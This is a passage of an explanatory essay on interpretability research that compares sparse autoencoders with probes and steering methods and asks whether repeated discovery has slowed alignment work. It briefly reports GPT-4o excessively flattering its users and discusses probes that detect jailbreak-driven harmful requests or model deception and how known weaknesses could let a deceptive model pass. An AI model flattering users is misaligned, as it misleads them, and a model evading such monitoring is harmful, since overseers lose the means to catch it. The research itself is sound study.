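DAS usually did best, so moving from neurons to directions can help. But Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that its success is unsurprising, because it's the only method that learns its directions from the researchers' hypothesis. Sparse-autoencoder features were generally no better than neurons. No method found the carried digit in Gemma-2, possibly because the model doesn't add numbers that way.

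### Detecting and steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting a concept in text and for making a model write about it. The concepts came from the published labels of sparse-autoencoder features for two Gemma-2 models, 500 for each of four layers. Methods that need labelled examples got 144 per concept, mostly written by language models.

To evaluate steering, a language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept ($c$), followed the user's instruction ($r$) and was fluent ($u$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

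$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/u}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a single rating of 0 makes the score 0. A model that writes about the Golden Gate Bridge without answering the question therefore scores 0.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights | | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, introduced in the same paper | 0.938 | 0.543 |
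| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | |

Taking the difference between averages, which Subramani's group had used to change sentiment in 2022, beat sparse autoencoders at both detection and steering. Linear probes were among the best detectors but steered even worse than sparse autoencoders. This repeats the earlier finding that a direction can reveal a concept without being the one the model uses.

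The detection results are weaker evidence about the models' internals than they seem, because a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914 without using those internals. Much of the sparse autoencoders' poor detection came from their labels. Wu and colleagues note that the automatic labels often describe single words and miss more abstract concepts. When they used labelled examples to choose the feature, its detection score rose to nearly the level of the other methods, but steering didn't improve.

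In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly reversed the steering result. They matched features to tags, such as "baseball", that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange forums, and kept the best matches that also seemed likely to affect the model's output. On several forums, these features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though prompting still did better.

The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, because Jørgensen and Hansen used different concepts and layers. Prompting also scored higher on their simpler labels. But the choice of features did matter, since the ones they selected steered better than randomly chosen features even with their original labels. AxBench therefore seems to have underestimated what the best features can do, though finding them took labelled data, which sparse autoencoders were supposed to make unnecessary.

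### Sparse autoencoders against ordinary probes

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether sparse autoencoder features make better probes on 113 classification tasks, such as telling whether a headline appeared on the front page. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. The competing methods, including ordinary logistic regression, used Gemma-2-9B's hidden states directly.

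They expected features to help when training data was scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, or when the test examples differed from the training examples. In those conditions an ordinary probe might rely on irrelevant details, whereas a few meaningful features should generalize.

For most comparisons, the study selected the best method on separate validation data, because reporting the best test-set result would have favoured whichever method had the most versions. It then checked whether adding sparse-autoencoder probes to the options improved the result on the test set. With plenty of balanced data, a sparse-autoencoder probe was selected for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. With scarce or unbalanced data, there was no meaningful gain. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, sparse-autoencoder probes didn't help when labels were wrong, and they often generalized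 worse to different test examples.

For example, one feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. The feature didn't respond to the French phrase at all, so it represented something narrower than its label suggested.

The results depended heavily on the strength of the baseline. Probes that read features only at the last token beat the baselines on 2.2 per cent of tasks. When Kantamneni and colleagues took each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, the share rose to 19.6 per cent. They then gave the ordinary probes a way to learn which tokens to read, and the share fell to 8.7 per cent. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a forum post about the paper, they call their results "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months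 earlier.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in 2025 on a task closer to AI safety. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect when a user wants help with something harmful. The test included new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous instruction.

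Linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new kinds of prompts. A single sparse-autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training data. About 20 features could, but they did clearly worse on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse when given the autoencoder's reconstruction of the hidden state instead of the original, so the autoencoder had apparently discarded some of the relevant information.

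The team then gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Smith and colleagues stressed that one failed task wouldn't have justified this decision, and that they had also considered similar results from other groups. These results aren't fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both probing studies, and Geiger and Jing Huang worked on both benchmarks. But the DeepMind team had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders and had good reason to hope for a better result.

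### Features in a random transformer

A sparse autoencoder can produce tens of thousands of features, too many for people to check. Researchers therefore often have a language model write a description of each feature from examples, then test whether the description predicts where the feature is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a good score on this test shows that the underlying model has learned anything.

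"Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers" compares sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters against ones trained on copies of the same models with random weights. Their interpretability scores were often similar, particularly for the larger models. Scores fell to about chance in a further control, where the model received fresh noise for every token, so that even repeats of the same word had different inputs.

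The control suggests that features can come from patterns in the text, which random weights can preserve, just as sentence length can still be recovered from an untrained BERT. If a random model turns each occurrence of "Paris" into similar hidden states, a sparse autoencoder can find an easily described "Paris" feature. Random networks may also make their inputs look sparser. Small experiments gave some support to both explanations.

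A different measure did separate the trained models from the random ones. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's activation that falls on token $t$, its entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature that responds only to "Paris" has an entropy of 0, while one that responds equally to four different tokens has an entropy of 2. In trained models, entropy increased in later layers, as we would expect if features become more abstract. In random models it tended to stay low. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that the usual scores can't show that sparse autoencoders learn something from trained models.

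The test uses the same logic as the random-encoder baselines that NLP researchers had used on probes since 2018. Heap and colleagues cite a 2018 paper on saliency maps for the idea, but they don't cite Zhang and Bowman's work on random encoders or Jawahar and colleagues' untrained BERT. They do discuss *Towards Monosemanticity*, which had already compared a trained one-layer transformer with a random one. The scores differed between the two, which fits the larger gap Heap and colleagues found in small models.

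Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized part of the autoencoder instead of the language model. In one version they fixed the feature directions at random values. In another they let each direction move, but only while its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. They report these overall figures for the restricted autoencoders and normal ones:

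| Measure | Restricted | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reconstructed | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automatic description score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The small differences support Heap and colleagues' warning about the usual scores, but the version with movable directions is less random than it sounds. Since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and still have a similarity of 0.6 to a true feature at right angles to that starting point. In a space with thousands of dimensions, where unrelated directions have a similarity close to zero, 0.6 is high. Such an autoencoder may have learned a good deal about the model, so its high scores are weaker evidence against the measures than those of an autoencoder with fully fixed directions.

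### Finding features nobody has named

When a simple baseline outperforms a newer tool, the newer tool adds little for that task. For example, if logistic regression can recognise harmful requests almost perfectly, there is no need to build a sparse autoencoder to do it. But comparing methods on known concepts doesn't test whether sparse autoencoders can find features that nobody has thought to label, which is their main purpose.

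There are some signs that newer methods can help with discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that responded to ungrammatical sentences but often did not match the labels in CoLA, a standard dataset for judging grammar. When they relabelled 1,000 of the sentences by majority vote among three language models, 25 per cent of the new labels differed from CoLA's. Smith and colleagues used features to discover that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, which a probe could have used to tell them apart.

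Both groups doubted that finding these flaws required a sparse autoencoder. Kantamneni and colleagues later found that ordinary logistic regression identified many of the same labelling mistakes in CoLA, although the single autoencoder feature was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences. Smith and colleagues thought they could probably have found the formatting problem by other means, given more time. But showing that a simple method can detect a known flaw is easier than discovering the flaw.

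Korznikov and colleagues tested discovery more directly by inventing the features to be found. They packed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four types of sparse autoencoder on this data. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four types reconstructed about 71 per cent of the variation, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features and the best recovered 43 per cent. They mainly found the most common ones. When all the features were equally common, the best type recovered 99.9 per cent.

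This is a problem for discovery, because the features that people haven't thought of are probably often rare. But synthetic data may differ from a language model's hidden states in ways that matter. A fairer test would be to plant unusual behaviours in a real model and give some teams sparse autoencoders and others only probes and prompts. If nobody told the teams what to look for, the number of behaviours each team found would measure discovery much better than accuracy on a known concept.

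## Does repeated discovery slow alignment research?

Repeated discovery has probably slowed alignment research somewhat, but nobody seems to have measured by how much. The clearest harm was in work on truth probes, where researchers adopted an old method without accounting for its known weaknesses. In other cases, repetition confirmed an earlier result in new models or led to a better explanation. Independent discovery is common throughout science, so repetition alone doesn't show that a field is working poorly.

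### Citing earlier work and building on it

A field is cumulative if researchers start from earlier results, take their known limits into account, and can say which questions are settled. More citations help, but they don't guarantee any of this. Readers who see a passing citation of Niu and colleagues, for example, may learn that the paper exists but not that it disputes BERT's layer order.

Researchers may also know work that they don't cite, so a reference list can wrongly suggest that they hadn't read it. Stephen Casper published his critique calling superposition a new name for entanglement online in 2023, and a commenter suggested that causal scrubbing might duplicate Geiger's work on causal abstraction. A developer of causal scrubbing replied that the team had known Geiger's work well, thought their own method was importantly different, and had forgotten to cite it.

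Agreeing on what is settled is harder, because researchers first need a test that both sides accept. In a 2023 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Casper said that people had been making much the same case for basic interpretability research since about 2017, without remarkable progress. Casper wanted more benchmarks and practical applications because they show more clearly whether a field is making progress.

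AxBench, the 2025 comparison of steering methods, shows how a shared test can help researchers build on earlier work. Jørgensen and Hansen started from its finding that sparse autoencoders performed poorly and identified one of that finding's limits.

### What repetition costs

Repeating old mistakes and arguments can take years, whereas plotting a model's attention again takes little time. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that newer research has reopened three debates: whether correlations are enough or researchers must show causes, whether simple features or complex subnetworks explain a model's behaviour, and how flexible a method such as a probe should be. In 2024, for instance, researchers called for checking sparse-autoencoder features with interventions, as Giulianelli's group had done for probes in 2018 and Elazar's group in 2021.

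Casper was more concerned about separate vocabularies. Safety researchers mostly hear about papers that other safety researchers discuss, so they may give one of Anthropic's methods more attention than similar methods from elsewhere. Casper's example was Anthropic's 2022 method that makes neurons compete, an idea known as lateral inhibition. Filan objected that Anthropic's paper mentions lateral inhibition, so Anthropic had hardly reinvented it. Casper agreed that Anthropic probably knew the earlier work, but said the problem was what the wider community talked about.

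Filan then asked which outside research the community undervalued. Casper admitted not having a very good answer, but suggested work on automatically generating inputs that expose a network's flaws. Casper had also listed 21 or 22 papers, mostly from outside the safety community, with practical uses for finding or fixing problems in models. Casper called the list subjective, and it is evidence that safety researchers overlooked useful work, not that they repeated it.

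Truth probes are a better example of repeated discovery slowing research. Someone who knew the NLP researchers' warnings might have tested contrast-consistent search on negated statements from the start. Instead, other groups found its weaknesses about a year later.

But knowing the warnings would not have solved the problem, because researchers would still have lacked reliable labels for what a model believes. In 2026, when the risk was well known, von Klinski and colleagues still found the problem in almost all the older lie detectors they tested.

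### The case for restating an idea

Some readers of Casper's critique defended reinvention. One argued that people don't see every consequence of what they already know, so a new description can be a useful shortcut. Working something out again can also teach a general method that reading the answer may not.

This reader linked to an essay with examples from other sciences. One is the potential function in physics, which Lagrange used to express all the gravitational forces on a group of bodies in a single formula. The function contained no new physics and mainly saved tedious calculation, but modern physics is hard to imagine without it.

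Casper, who posts as scasper, agreed that reframing can be productive but replied that the essay didn't show it to be reliably good. Casper thought the new terms for superposition had caused "generational confusion", and said the difference in terminology had been personally confusing and limiting.

In the interview with Filan, though, Casper gave an example of how repeated discovery can be useful. Turing machines and the lambda calculus turned out to be equivalent ways of defining computation, and studying both arguably taught researchers more than studying one would have.

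Two descriptions are most useful once someone has connected them, because results about one can then help with the other. Geiger and colleagues did this when they described causal abstraction and causal scrubbing in a single theory. Without such a connection, researchers may end up with two vocabularies and little benefit from either. Making these connections is a better reason to cite earlier work than giving credit, even when the new version is an improvement.

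Another reader doubted that Casper's examples were reinvention. The reader wrote that groups often use different names for one idea, and that with hindsight one can find precedents for almost any paper. A stronger case would need an older paper that made the same points with very similar experiments. Casper replied, without naming a duplicated experiment, that the newer work had started a line of research that was causing confusion and redundant effort, so the problem went beyond missing citations.

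The reader's standard is useful but too strict. It would exclude most of the work on attention sinks, which went well beyond the 2019 papers but could still have started from them.

### Multiple discovery in other sciences

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once the preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any single inventor.

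In 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton proposed that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need a special explanation (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). For example, other scientists later made many of the discoveries that Henry Cavendish had not shared before he died. The claim is hard to test, because for any discovery made only once, one can say that somebody else would eventually have made it. But the examples show that repetition is common in healthy sciences.

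*Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) includes cases in which a scientist unknowingly repeats a discovery made years earlier. Merton thought discoveries become almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are working on the problem. Attention sinks fit this account well, since several groups found them once researchers could plot a transformer's attention.

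Merton also described a kind of repetition that does indicate a problem, which he called "repetition without extension." Historians, inventors, lawyers, Marxists and anti-Marxists, among others, had repeatedly noticed multiple discoveries for centuries, but had hardly developed the idea. Merton suspected that scientists avoided the subject because it was painful. Few of them stay calm when they learn that their best work is "only" a rediscovery.

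So we can judge a repeated finding by whether the later work adds anything. The research on attention sinks clearly did, because it identified a cause. Repeating the probing experiments on BERT's layer order in decoders adds less, because it doesn't explain why the order appears.

### When agreement is independent evidence

If two groups reach the same result without knowing of each other, it seems more likely to be true. How much more likely depends on whether both could have made the same mistake.

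Suppose a method always detects an effect that exists, but also reports one by mistake in a quarter of the cases where there is none. If we start out thinking the effect is as likely to exist as not, one positive result raises the probability to 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 80 per cent. After a second positive result, it is

$$P(\text{effect exists}) = \frac{1}{1 + 0.25\,c}$$

where $c$ is the chance that the second study is wrong if the first one was. If their errors are independent, $c$ is 0.25 and the probability rises to 94 per cent. If the second study has exactly the same flaw, $c$ is 1 and the probability stays at 80 per cent. The second group has then added nothing, even if it had never heard of the first.

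Merton's account gives a reason to expect shared errors. Scientists who work far apart still respond to "much the same social and intellectual forces", so they tend to choose similar questions and tools. In interpretability they often share several other things as well:

| What the studies share | Example | What agreement can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Method | probing for layer order in BERT and in decoders | that the measure reflects the distance between words |
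| Training data and model family | previous-token heads across sizes of Pythia | that their timing depends on Pythia's training recipe |
| Architecture | attention sinks in BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-2 | that sinks depend on softmax attention |
| Researchers | the two 2025 studies of sparse-autoencoder probes | that the same assumptions shaped both |

A shared architecture differs from a shared flaw in the method. Attention sinks do occur in all three models, so the agreement is sound for those models, but it is weak evidence about models without softmax. Gu and colleagues had to change the type of attention to test whether sinks occur without softmax.

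Using a different method often matters more than not knowing about the first group's work. The caching failure in Llama-2, for instance, was obvious whatever the researchers had read. Prior knowledge matters more when a result involves judgement, such as deciding what a neuron's top examples have in common. Researchers who know the earlier paper can even provide better evidence, because they can choose a method that doesn't share its weaknesses.

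The two October 2023 papers on task vectors and function vectors had both advantages, because the groups worked independently and used different methods.

Agreement among published papers may also look stronger than it is, because a group that failed to replicate a BERT finding in Llama might never have published the result.

### Have the communities merged?

By late 2026 the two communities had moved much closer together, at least in their workshops and surveys. In 2024 Lawrence Chan, who led the work on causal scrubbing, and Atticus Geiger, who developed causal abstraction for neural networks, both helped organise a mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that such meetings often have long-established NLP researchers as speakers, and that many NLP researchers now call their own work mechanistic.

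Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that money and attention are part of the reason. Charities linked to effective altruism have granted millions of dollars for mechanistic interpretability, and many students want to work on it. They also credit the newer community with making the whole field popular, a benefit to weigh against any duplicated work.

The AI safety organisation Apollo Research combined the views of about 30 researchers from companies, universities and non-profits, including Nanda, Geiger and Casper, in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025). The review says that probes need carefully chosen data and detect correlations rather than causes, so the old warnings about probing have reached the newer community.

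The review by Sharkey and colleagues traces polysemantic neurons back to papers from 2015 and 2016, several years before the ones that Saphra and Wiegreffe credit. But its brief history of mechanistic interpretability goes from early studies of image models to recent research, leaving out the BERT studies. Sharkey and colleagues note that the review doesn't necessarily reflect any one author's views, so it is better evidence that they collaborated than that they agreed.

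The November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues gives more space to the older work. Its authors include Saphra, Elazar, Hassan Sajjad, who studied neurons in BERT, and Yoshua Bengio. Casper had accused the newer community of neglecting Bengio's 2012 work on entanglement. The history section covers probing from 2015 onwards, research on BERT and the debate about whether attention explains a model's behaviour. Later sections cover control tasks, amnesic probing and standards for probing studies.

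The survey also comes with code notebooks that reproduce key findings, and its overview of methods marks which cited works are formally published and which have not been peer reviewed. This should help newcomers start from earlier results and learn their limits. The survey does less to establish which findings are settled. Barez and colleagues say that the field's standards are still evolving, and they cite recent calls for reproducible and falsifiable claims. They propose a common framework for evaluating such claims, but it will help only if other researchers use it.

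A survey by people from both communities can't show that most researchers now know both literatures. Individual papers still vary in how well they cite earlier work. In 2026, Usama and Chang cited Belinkov's review of probing, while Bali and colleagues left out Trott's recent study of attention heads. That omission has little to do with the old divide between the communities. Casper said in the interview with Filan that nobody can read all of the machine learning literature, and that this had limited Casper's own reading.

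### How much has alignment research lost?

How much repeated discovery slows alignment research also depends on how much interpretability has contributed to safety. In August 2025, Goodfire, an interpretability company, and Anthropic organised a meeting of academic and industry researchers on the field's next five years. Potts (2025) wrote in a discussion paper for the meeting, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, that interpretability had not come close to making AI safer. Potts, who worked with Geiger on causal abstraction, thought safety gains had come mostly from testing models' behaviour, adjusting their training and designing the surrounding software well.

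Potts gave the example of GPT-4o, which at one point flattered its users excessively. People noticed this from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives. As far as is publicly known, nobody used circuit analysis or any other mechanistic method to find or fix the problem.

By contrast, Potts credits interpretability with several improvements to models. Research on induction heads led to better state space models, which are an alternative to transformers. The study of attention sinks and outlier values contributed to many other advances. So two of the findings with the clearest precedents in earlier work have proved useful, though mainly for building more capable models.

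If Potts is right that safety depended mostly on other methods, repeated work in interpretability can't have delayed it much by 2025. Casper would probably reply that duplicated effort is one reason interpretability had contributed so little. The available evidence can't settle this, since nobody knows what the same researchers would have achieved if they had read more of the earlier work.

Repeated discovery could become a bigger problem. Potts expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise and situations become more adversarial, and therefore recommends a serious long-term investment in interpretability. Developers might then rely on a probe to catch deception that their other tests had missed. If the probe's designers had overlooked a known weakness, the developers could approve a dangerous model.
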